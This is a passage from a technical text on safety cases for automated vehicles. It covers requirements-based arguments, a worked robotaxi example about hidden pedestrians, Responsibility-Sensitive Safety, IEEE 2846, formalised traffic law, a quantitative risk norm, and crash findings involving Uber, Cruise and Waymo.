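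6. Verify each component, and then the assembled system, against its requirements.
7. Validate the whole vehicle.

Under ISO 26262, engineers break a safety goal down into functional requirements and then specify technical ones, as Beckers, Côté and colleagues describe in *A structured and systematic model-based development method for automotive systems*. For example, "slow down near hidden areas" is a functional requirement, and "report new objects within 0.4 seconds" is a technical one.

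Engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avert it. These ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). As Graubohm and Maurer explain in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2024), a German handbook chapter on design, the level caps the rate of random hardware failures and determines which methods engineers must use to avoid design mistakes. Without a driver, nobody on board can avert the harm by braking, so some hazards should be rated higher than in an ordinary car.

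ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics but not nominal performance, according to the scope note in BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety vocabulary*, the British edition of the standard's first part. It applies to a car with a failed brake controller, while ISO 21448 applies to a car that works as designed but drives too fast past a parked van. Manufacturers can use the same chain of steps for both kinds of hazard.

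Engineers often draw the chain as a V. The left arm runs down from the whole vehicle to its components, and the right arm runs back up through the tests, with each level of testing opposite the requirements it checks. Graubohm and Maurer trace this V-model to software projects at NASA and object that it implies a complete set of requirements at the start. In automated driving, a safety analysis can force engineers to change the intended function. ISO 26262 puts the concept phase, which includes the hazard analysis, in a separate block before the V. Graubohm and Maurer instead propose a loop in which engineers return to the description of the function as soon as they meet a conflict they cannot resolve. A third edition of the standard is in preparation, and the German standards institute DIN lists the concept part under a new title, "Product development at the item level", on its project page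 *Road vehicles*.

To make the argument traceable, engineers record a link from each requirement to the safety goal it serves and to the tests that check it. They can then search for goals without requirements and requirements without tests. When a component changes, they can follow the links to everything the change might affect. They can't find an overlooked hazard this way, because it has no entry in the records.

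In a requirements-based argument, each test has to show that the vehicle meets a stated requirement, such as braking at a given rate on a wet road, and the reasoning connects that requirement to safety. The tests do not have to represent all the traffic in the ODD, as they would in a test-based argument. Assessors also examine the process: who looked for hazards, by what method, and who reviewed the result. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, propose that certification authorities audit this process and repeat a random part of the maker's verification. In their view, the main purpose of road trials is to find missing requirements, each of which should lead to a revised specification, a more faithful simulator, a new test case, or several of these.

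### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a company is designing a robotaxi for city streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. The ODD includes parked vehicles and wet roads but excludes ice and snow. The engineers assume that the car can always brake at 6.5 m/s². *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem et al., 2023) takes this value from the lower end of what ordinary cars achieve. In winter conditions, braking can drop below 1 m/s². A car that stops from 25 km/h in 11 metres would then need more than 31 metres, so the argument fails if the car drives onto ice without detecting it.

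The hazard is that the car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The harm can be severe even at fairly low speeds, the situation is common, and the pedestrian has little chance to react. The engineers assume they have listed the ways a person can appear. Graubohm and colleagues point out that a child might also jump out of one of the parked cars, a case their own model does not cover.

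No useful speed guarantees that the vehicle will never hit anyone who steps out. A sprinter at 10 metres per second covers a one-metre gap in a tenth of a second. When the researchers assumed sprinters, black ice and slow reactions all at once, their speed limit beside the parked vehicle fell below one centimetre per second. The company therefore adopts a weaker goal, to avoid hitting anyone who steps out at up to 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Graubohm and colleagues use this value too, although it excludes people who run. They note that even young children can run at about 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second.

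Next comes the car's behaviour. Let s be the distance to the point where a person could step into its path, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. The car travels vt before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) while braking, so it stops in time if

vt + v²/(2a) < s

Solving for the speed gives

v < √(a²t² + 2as) − at

With a reaction time of one second, the limit is 39 km/h at 20 metres, 24 km/h at 10 metres and 14 km/h at 5 metres. The limit keeps falling as the car approaches, until the sensors can see round the front of the van. In Graubohm and colleagues' simulation, a car passing one metre from a large camper van had to slow to less than 1 metre per second. On a narrow street with three camper vans and even less room, the journey took 29 seconds instead of 17.

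The car doesn't have to stop if it will get past before the person reaches its path. Let d be the sideways gap between the car and the van, and w the person's speed, so that the person needs d/w seconds to cross the gap. A car that is exactly its stopping distance away will arrive in t + v/(2a) seconds at a steady speed. If the person needs at least that long, the car can always either stop or get past first. This gives a limit for steady driving:

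v ≤ 2a(d/w − t)

| Gap between car and van | Walker, 1 s reaction | Walker, 0.5 s reaction | Running child, 1 s reaction | Running child, 0.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | none | 6 km/h | none | none |
| 2 m | 12 km/h | 35 km/h | none | 10 km/h |
| 2.5 m | 26 km/h | 50 km/h | none | 19 km/h |
| 3 m | 41 km/h | 64 km/h | 4 km/h | 27 km/h |

"None" means that no steady speed is safe, and the car has to creep until it can see past the van. An extra metre of room or half a second less delay greatly raises the safe speed, and so does assuming that people walk rather than run. With a one-second reaction and a gap of 2.5 metres, the car can travel at up to 26 km/h if people walk, but no steady speed is safe if children run.

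The company writes two behaviour requirements. The car must pass a parked van at no more than 25 km/h with a gap of at least 2.5 metres. If the street is too narrow for that gap, the car must slow down according to the sight-distance formula.

### Requirements for the components, and their tests

The engineers divide the one-second reaction time into 0.4 seconds for perception to detect and classify the person, 0.2 for planning and 0.4 for the brakes to take effect. Graubohm and colleagues report that some perception systems need 0.4 seconds or less. If perception in this system took 0.6, the 26 km/h in the table would drop to 17. The requirement also has to define when the reaction time starts. If a detector needs another 20 centimetres of a walking person to be visible before it responds, that adds an eighth of a second, which the one-second total does not include.

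From 25 km/h the car stops in 10.7 metres, so perception must detect a person at least 11 metres ahead. To slow gently from 50 to 25 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, the car must detect much earlier, about 61 metres away, that the van could be hiding somebody. This requires the software to treat space outside the sensors' view as unknown rather than empty.

These numbers determine the tests. On a track, engineers measure the braking rate on wet surfaces with worn tyres. They drive past parked vans with different gaps and compare the car's speed with the rule. Suppose the perception system must detect a person within 0.4 seconds in 999 cases out of 1,000. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. Those trials support the claim only if the dummies and recordings resemble the people on real streets, including small children in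 dark coats. The requirements-based argument therefore still needs representative tests, but only for the perception component.

The company also tests the whole car with a dummy that steps out from behind a van. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, uses a similar test for emergency braking, with a child dummy moving at 5 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues note that this test is difficult to use for an ADS because the car may slow down by itself. Testers have to time the dummy to the car's actual speed, or the two may never meet.

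Suppose the dummy comes into view when the car is 10 metres away, travelling at 25 km/h with a gap of 2.5 metres. Perception responds in 0.4 seconds, the brakes work perfectly, and the car hits the dummy at about 10 km/h. Every component has met its requirement. The fault lies in the speed rule, which was based on the assumption that a car able to get past before the dummy would hold its speed. This car brakes for everyone it sees, so it arrives later, when the dummy is already in its path.

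The engineers could make the car keep going, but then its safety would depend on the person not speeding up, and the person could still walk into its side. If it always brakes, it has to be past the crossing point by the time it would have come to rest, and the limit becomes

v ≤ a(d/w − t)

The value is now 13 km/h, half the earlier 26 km/h. Traceability now saves work because the links lead from the speed rule to both detection ranges and to the tests that the engineers must repeat. The range for people falls from 11 metres to 5, while the range for hidden areas rises from 61 metres to 63.

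Component tests alone would not have revealed the mistake. A few tests of the whole car could have, if testers varied the dummy's timing around the stopping distance. Testers can work out which timings to try from the formula, but not from a catalogue of parked-van scenarios alone.

### How the safety case fits together

The calculation about the van is one branch of a safety case. The company also has to show that its engineers looked for hazards competently, that it has obeyed the law, and that its reasoning deserves trust. In their paper on harmonised structure, Loba and colleagues assign these tasks to separate arguments:

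| Argument | What it has to show | For the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its ODD | The car keeps to the speed rule, and the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria |
| Process | The organisation is able to develop such a vehicle | Trained staff searched for hazards by a defined method, and others reviewed their work |
| Conformance | Development follows suitable standards | The company justifies its choice of standards and shows that it followed them |
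| Compliance | Development obeys the law | The company has turned legal duties into engineering requirements |
| Context | Outsiders have the background to judge the claims | The documents describe the ODD and define terms such as "hidden area" |
| Soundness | The maker has dealt with doubts about the argument itself | Independent reviewers have tried to refute the assumption about walking speed |

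The product and process arguments together form the risk argument, which explains how the company reduces the risk. A confidence argument gives reasons to believe particular steps. Loba and colleagues attach a piece of it to each step in the safety case that needs support, and use the soundness argument to explain how the pieces combine.

They place conformance and compliance beneath the process argument, whereas earlier work kept them apart. Conformance means meeting standards, which a company chooses, while compliance means obeying the law, which it does not choose. Both require judgment. No agreed list of standards exists for automated driving, so the company has to defend its selection, and courts have rarely interpreted the relevant laws. For instance, the EU's 2022 regulation requires "risk minimising behaviour" around hidden pedestrians but, as Graubohm and colleagues observe, does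 not describe that behaviour further. A company could cite this clause to support a speed of either 13 km/h or 26 km/h.

In the subtitles of both papers by Loba and colleagues, "requirement-based" refers to requirements on the safety argument, such as "the safety case shall include a compliance argument", not to requirements on the vehicle, such as a speed limit beside parked vans. Loba and colleagues derive ten of these structural requirements from the literature and from their own experience of writing and assessing safety cases. A safety case could satisfy all ten and still draw most of its evidence from distance driven. The structure makes gaps easier to see, but it does not justify specific values, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

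In their later paper, on the life cycle of the argument, Loba and colleagues find that car companies often assemble the argument at the end, from whatever documents development has produced. They want engineers to develop it together with the vehicle, in three phases. In baselining, the company starts from a general pattern that could fit many systems. In evolution, engineers fill in the pattern's placeholders, remove branches that do not apply and add missing ones. Continuous maintenance begins when the vehicle enters service.

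If the robotaxi company had worked this way, it would have written the claim "the car avoids pedestrians who emerge from hidden areas" before building the perception system. It would have had to ask early on how fast those pedestrians move and what the car does when it sees one. A company that asks only after the track tests may already have bought sensors and brakes suited to the wrong pedestrian speed.

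During maintenance, the company monitors safety performance indicators, which might include the share of people emerging from behind parked vehicles who move faster than 1.6 metres per second. Loba and colleagues describe three possible responses when an indicator crosses its threshold. Engineers may adjust the assumption or the threshold, change the structure of the argument (perhaps by adding a separate claim for streets near schools), or correct the general pattern so that future projects use the corrected version. Loba and colleagues expect many early alarms to need only an adjustment. This is plausible, since nobody has good data before launch, but adjustments also give a company under commercial pressure an easy way to silence an alarm. The safety case should therefore explain why the new threshold is still safe.

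### Whether the requirements are enough

The main strength of this approach is that it supports claims about untested cases. The speed rule depends on a gap, a reaction time, a braking rate and a walking speed, so it also applies to a van in a street that no test car has visited. The approach also states each assumption explicitly, so an assessor can challenge it. Passing a track test with a 5 km/h dummy also shows nothing about running children, but that omission is harder to notice in a test result.

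A stated assumption can still leave some risk. Suppose a fleet passes 10 million parked vehicles a day, somebody steps out dangerously close once in 100 million passes, and one in five of these people runs. If the cars avoid everyone who walks but hit everyone who runs, they will hit about seven people a year while meeting all their requirements. Graubohm and colleagues say that to quantify this residual risk, a maker needs to know how often pedestrians step out from hidden areas in its ODD. That frequency is part of the operational profile, so the requirements-based argument depends on some of the same data as the test-based one.

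The company could write stricter requirements, but they would slow down passengers and other drivers. Koopman and colleagues criticise an early set of formal driving rules because it implied driving at 10 to 15 mph where a child is playing near parked cars, while people, they say, drive there safely at 20 to 25. Graubohm and colleagues reply, in effect, that people already accept some of these collisions in today's traffic. They argue that developers should not decide alone which collisions to accept, and that society could also remove the hidden areas, for instance by changing where people park. Until somebody decides which collisions are acceptable, the company can prove that the car obeys its speed rule but has no agreed standard for showing that the rule is strict enough.

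Even a strict rule covers only the situations it describes, and Koopman and colleagues call the discovery of requirements a "necessarily incomplete task". A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how little an uncovered situation can differ from a covered one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the American crash investigators, describes an empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a primary school. A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue of oncoming traffic and crossed quickly between two of the waiting vehicles, and the Waymo car hit her. She reported minor injuries. A rule for pedestrians who walk out from behind parked vehicles would not have covered her, because the vehicles were queuing and she was moving fast.

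According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to less than 6 mph before contact. The company's model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison concerns the response once she was visible. The speed beforehand mattered too. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car that can slow from 17 mph to 6 could have stopped in the same distance from

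√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

The limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 15 mph the car would have stopped before reaching her, if she had come into view at the same distance and it had braked equally hard.

NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation five days later. The investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the children nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in such places. If Waymo's requirements allowed 17 mph there, the car could have hit the child while meeting all of them.

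## Driving rules and risk limits designed to leave no gaps

A speed limit for passing parked vans doesn't cover a child who runs between queuing cars, and a longer list of rules would still miss some situations. Two groups of engineers have tried to design methods that cover every situation without listing them all first. Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, wrote a few general rules and argued that a vehicle obeying them never causes a collision. A group in Sweden instead set a limit on how often each kind of harm may happen, whatever the situation.

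### The safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

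For the first rule, the vehicle has to stay far enough back to stop in time. In the worst case, the car ahead suddenly brakes hard while the vehicle behind is still speeding up and has yet to react. The minimum distance is then

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

- v₁ is the speed of the vehicle behind, and v₂ the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ is the reaction time of the vehicle behind.
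- a is the most that it may accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking that it will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking that it expects from the car ahead.

The first two terms give the distance covered before the vehicle brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, d is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

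d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

or about two seconds' driving. Changing one assumption can change the distance a great deal:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Own braking halved to 2 m/s², as on a wet road | 95.5 m |
| Braking of both cars halved | 70.5 m |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Car ahead may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Car ahead may stop dead | 65.4 m |

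If part of the driving software runs outside the vehicle, any communication delay lengthens the reaction time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) extends RSS to assess such services.

### The proof by induction

RSS calls a situation dangerous when two vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The vehicle must then make a "proper response". If it is following another car, it may accelerate by no more than a during its reaction time, and must then brake by at least b until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof for following another car goes like this:

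1. The vehicle sets off only when its distance is safe.
2. Before it can hit the car ahead, the distance must first become unsafe. At that moment the distance is still just enough.
3. By the definition of d, a vehicle that now responds properly will stop in time.
4. The episode ends with a safe distance or a standstill. A stopped vehicle may not set off until the distance is safe, which leads back to step 1.

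A collision therefore cannot occur in the first episode or any later one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe distance and a response for sideways movement in the same way, and extend the method to junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas. In traffic, the vehicle calculates how each other road user limits its acceleration and obeys the strictest limit.

RSS avoids a catalogue of scenarios by checking the automated vehicle against each other vehicle separately. A motorway scene with 30 other vehicles gives 30 pairs to check. The proof holds for every combination of positions and speeds that satisfies its assumptions, so nobody has to choose test values, such as ten for each of ten parameters.

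A vehicle that follows the rules can still be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot avoid another vehicle that swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim only that the rule-following vehicle will never be part of the cause. They argue that if all road users followed the rules, there would be no collisions, a result they call "utopia".

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks part of the argument by machine. It uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the absence of lengthwise collisions, and carries the proof over to executable code. This removes most doubt about the algebra, but doubt remains about the assumptions, which the argument relies on instead of a list of situations.

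### Ice, brakes and boulders

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined those assumptions in a project supported by Intel, which then owned Mobileye. They first found a gap in the formula. The original proof assumes that the car ahead can brake harder than the vehicle behind. If the vehicle behind has the better brakes, the two can collide while both are still moving, even though the calculations show the rear vehicle stopping behind the car ahead.

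Swapping the brakes in the example, so that b = 8 and B = 4, shows this. The formula then gives a safe distance of zero, but the vehicle behind gains 0.75 metres on the car ahead during the half-second reaction time and another 1.1 metres before its better brakes slow it to the same speed. It therefore needs a gap of at least 1.9 metres. Koopman and colleagues add a term for such cases.

Gaps caused by physical conditions are harder to close, because braking depends on the tyres, the slope, the curve of the road and the surface under each wheel. The car ahead may brake on a cleared strip of road while the vehicle behind has its tyres on ice. For two cars at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has strong brakes and the front car has weak ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car has strong brakes.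 Passengers would not accept a vehicle that always kept the larger distance. But if the vehicle keeps the dry-road distance of 40 metres when it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it can hit the stopped car ahead at 53 km/h.

Some events violate the assumptions. A boulder may fall on the car ahead and stop it suddenly, or the brakes of the vehicle behind may fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not hold if the car ahead brakes harder than B, the assumed maximum, and that a very large B makes the vehicle drive too cautiously for normal traffic. They want regulators to choose the values.

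Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, such as "flat and dry" or "steep with ice patches". Engineers prove the rules for the worst case within each part, and the vehicle switches between parts as conditions change. The proof depends on the vehicle recognising which part it is in. This is an improvement because engineers can test how often the vehicle mistakes ice for dry road, but these tests give a probability, so the guarantee is no stronger than that probability.

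*VLM-CASE* (2026) also argues that values fixed at design time are either unsafe or too cautious. It uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on both images and text, to adapt the safety margins to the context. The safety argument must then also assume that the model interprets the road correctly.

### What the vehicle fails to see

RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. If the car ahead is travelling at 18 metres per second but the sensors measure 20, the calculated safe distance is 4.8 metres too short. If they miss the car, the vehicle calculates no distance to it. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) lists perfect detection of all road users and a system that never malfunctions among the model's assumptions.

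The rules help engineers decide which perception errors matter. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that an error is harmless if the vehicle can still comply with the safety model, for example when it misjudges a distant car. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a probabilistic version of RSS that uses the perception system's confidence as a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle's actions are safe. The bound is useful only if that confidence is accurate.

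Mobileye aims for zero failures in the vehicle's decisions and measures perception by its failure rate. It uses two perception subsystems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, so that both must miss an object before the vehicle does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted at most one death per billion hours, and argued that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate perception.

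The calculation works if the subsystems fail independently. Suppose each subsystem fails in one hour out of 32,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 95,000 hours without a failure. Both subsystems would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand has a shared cause, such as heavy spray, they fail together about once in 32 million hours, which is about 30 times too often. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software also applies here.

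### Blame and risk

Even with perfect sensors, a vehicle can obey RSS and still hit something. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a car that swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle to the car following it. The following car had kept a safe distance from the moving car, but that distance may be too short to stop before hitting the stationary vehicle. They do not hold the following car responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead would also keep a safe distance. A ladder in the lane could cause the same kind of crash.

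RSS treats children behind parked cars similarly: the vehicle may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump out in front of it. Yet Graubohm and colleagues find that other parts of the RSS literature may require speeds below 10 km/h near hidden areas, and they call the explanations seemingly contradictory. They also observe that RSS is mainly a way to exclude responsibility, not to argue that the risk is reasonable. A fleet could therefore cause no accidents in the RSS sense and still be involved in many.

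In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), two of the inventors of RSS, now require two things in addition to RSS: a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers, and the elimination of unreasonable risk, with the company open about where it draws the boundary. Mobileye (2026) reported that in March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for vehicles that drive themselves within an ODD. The recommendation concerns how the company manages safety and does not prove that the RSS assumptions hold on the road.

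### What IEEE 2846 adopted

Mobileye's model was one of the contributions to IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022. The standard keeps the idea of explicit assumptions about other road users but doesn't require the RSS formula. For a set of common situations, it specifies which properties of other road users' movement a safety model must bound. When the vehicle follows a car, for instance, the model must include a maximum deceleration for the car ahead.

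In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) wrote these bounds as symbols, without numbers. It defined "reasonably foreseeable" as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. This gives the manufacturer a lot of freedom in choosing the values. The overview's examples of pedestrian speeds range from an average of 1.5 metres per second at a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 metres per second for someone running. German rules provide a rare fixed value by allowing a vehicle to assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. In the worked example, this assumption adds 5 metres to the distance.

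IEEE also stated that the list of situations was not exhaustive. A 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds lane changes and more types of road user. A separate guide, IEEE 3321 (2024), explains how to choose and validate the values. The standard does not cover perception or prediction errors, and IEEE says that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A maker can therefore cite IEEE 2846 to show that it has stated certain assumptions, but needs other evidence that they are true and sufficient.

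### Traffic law in formal logic

Traffic law looks like a ready-made set of rules that society has already accepted. Researchers translate it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a given time. A simple rule might be:

always (the light is red → the car is not in the junction)

A computer can check any planned path against this rule. But a car already in the junction when the light changes breaks it, so the translated rule needs an exception that human drivers understand without being told.

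*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys translations of German law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, into formal logic. Some of these logics also measure how far a vehicle is from breaking a rule. When rules conflict, a planner can break the least important first, as in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). Ranking the rules is a further judgement that the engineers have to defend. Translation is also becoming more systematic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns written rules into the programming language Prolog in four stages.

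*SanDRA* (2025) uses formal rules to check the driving decisions of a language model. One is the German requirement that the distance to the vehicle ahead must "generally" be large enough to stop safely if that vehicle brakes suddenly. To compute this distance, the researchers need braking values for both vehicles, as in RSS. The law does not give these values, although the rule's safety depends on them. Somebody also has to decide what "generally" permits.

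Even perfect compliance with driving rules does not establish a low accident rate. A vehicle can keep to the speed limit and still drive too fast past a school. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that it is hard to show either that any set of rule-based safety goals is complete or that following it prevents accidents.

### A budget for harm

Warg and colleagues start from the outcome instead. They divide harm into classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and set a maximum frequency for each. They also include frightening near misses, which may happen more often. Then they divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Each type gets a share of the budget, and each becomes one safety goal. The condition for every class of harm j is

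f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j)

where f(j,k) is the frequency of harm j from incident type k, and F(j) is the limit for that harm.

Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour, or one in 100 million hours. This is about 27 times stricter than the American human death rate at 25 miles per hour. A company might define only two types and use these invented figures:

| Incident type | Share of the limit, per hour | Fraction that are fatal | Maximum rate of incidents |
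|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 20 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (one in 8.3 million hours) |
| Every other crash, including those the vehicle provokes between others | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 200 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (one in 1.25 million hours) |

If both rates stay below their maximums, deaths stay below the limit. The two types cover every case because the second includes everything that the first does not. A lorry hitting a ladder falls into the second type even if nobody at the company has considered ladders.

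### Why the situations need no list

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard in each operational situation before they write safety goals. Warg and colleagues argue that this is unworkable for an ADS because the number of situations is virtually infinite, and unnecessary because the safety goals limit outcomes in all of them.

They add that an automated driving system's behaviour partly determines the situations it encounters. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared. With a human driver, engineers can use statistics to estimate how often someone needs to brake harder than that. An automated vehicle that has detected the fault can slow down and leave more room, so that it almost never needs to brake harder. Engineers who put a fixed frequency of hard braking into the hazard analysis are therefore assuming part of the design that the analysis is supposed to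 guide.

Engineers still need scenarios to design a vehicle that meets the limits, and Warg and colleagues say that much of the complexity remains at that stage. They see RSS as a possible part of such a design, but object that it considers neither how often incidents happen nor how severe they are. Both affect whether a vehicle meets the limits. If a car ahead brakes harder than the maximum RSS assumes once in 100,000 hours, and one such event in 1,000 kills somebody, these events alone use up the whole limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

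### Meeting the numbers

Showing that a vehicle meets the limits may take decades, far longer than setting them. By the zero-failure formula, 95% confidence that it meets the fatality limit requires 300 million hours of driving without a fatal accident. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would take 36 years to reach that total at 25 miles per hour. The limits for incident types can be tested sooner because all collisions of a type count, not only fatal ones. The same fleet would need about three years without a collision with an unprotected person, and about five months without any other crash.

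No present fleet would meet these limits. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury is 0.67 per million miles, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at the same speed, which is about 18 times the two limits combined. Many of those crashes were light bumps, and the invented fractions greatly overstate how likely those are to kill. For this reason, Warg and colleagues recommend separating types by impact speed, with one type for collisions with people below 10 km/h and another for faster ones. Each type can then have a more accurate limit, but the company needs evidence for more numbers.

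If these fractions are wrong, a company can meet every safety goal and still exceed the limit. For example, if one in 10 collisions with an unprotected person is fatal, instead of one in 20, the total could reach 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Warg and colleagues expect traffic research to supply good values. That seems reasonable for ordinary collisions at known speeds, but less so for crashes that the vehicle provokes between other people, which they admit are harder to define.

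A design can also meet a total risk limit while distributing the risk unfairly. Warg and colleagues give the example of a design in which all the permitted deaths are children, because children are harder for the vehicle to avoid. Hardly anyone would accept that design, even though it stays within the limit. Society therefore has to decide who bears the risk as well as how large it may be.

In a later paper, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues have the vehicle assess during the drive whether it is keeping to the norm. It considers its own capability, the outside conditions and how well it and other road users could control a dangerous event, then adjusts how cautiously it drives. A car that detects rain could leave 96 metres instead of 40. For the unexpected ladder, it would need an estimate of how often unseen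 objects lie in the road, and the company would have to show that the estimate is right.

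## Missing requirements and learned components

The main objection to a requirements-based argument is that a vehicle can meet every written requirement and still be unsafe because its makers omitted a necessary one. The ladder in the road was an invented example, but official findings about Uber, Cruise and Waymo provide three real ones. In each case, the missing requirement can be stated in one sentence.

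### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's ADS killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a place with no crossing. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software interpreted her from then on:

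| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
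| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known speed. It also did not predict, by default, that people would cross a road away from a crossing. It could predict such a path from a person's movement, but only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never consistently classified her as one.

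When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. It was also designed to brake no harder than 7 m/s², and to brake that hard only if that would prevent the collision. Stopping in the remaining 22 metres would have required about 8.4 m/s², so the software planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

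The system had no requirement to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, or to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. The emergency braking rule was wrong, but the car would not have needed it if those two requirements had been in place. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own braking limits.

Uber also relied on the person in the driver's seat to brake in emergencies, but this requirement was unmet because she was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB identified her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

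More driving would probably not have helped. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, which their training covered. The company knew about the hazard but had assigned it to the operators rather than the software. Comparing the hazards in the training course with those in the software design would have exposed the gap, as would a track test. After the crash, Thatcham Research in Britain drove a standard Volvo of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in its own cars, either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed. By the time Uber resumed testing that December, its software allowed for people crossing anywhere and retained each object's history.

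### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*.

After a collision, Cruise's software decided whether the car should stay where it was or move out of traffic, based on features such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise submitted, explains that the software mistook this collision for a side impact. Carrier Management (2024) reported the engineering firm Exponent's finding that most of the woman's body was out of the lidar's view. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging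 incident* (2024) adds that her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

Cruise required its car to stay put after certain collisions, and the car failed to do so. The missing requirement was more basic. After a possible collision with a person, the car should not move until it has located that person. Pulling over was a safety measure, much like the automated lorry's minimal risk manoeuvre. A test that checked only whether the car reliably pulled over after a side impact would have counted this manoeuvre as a success.

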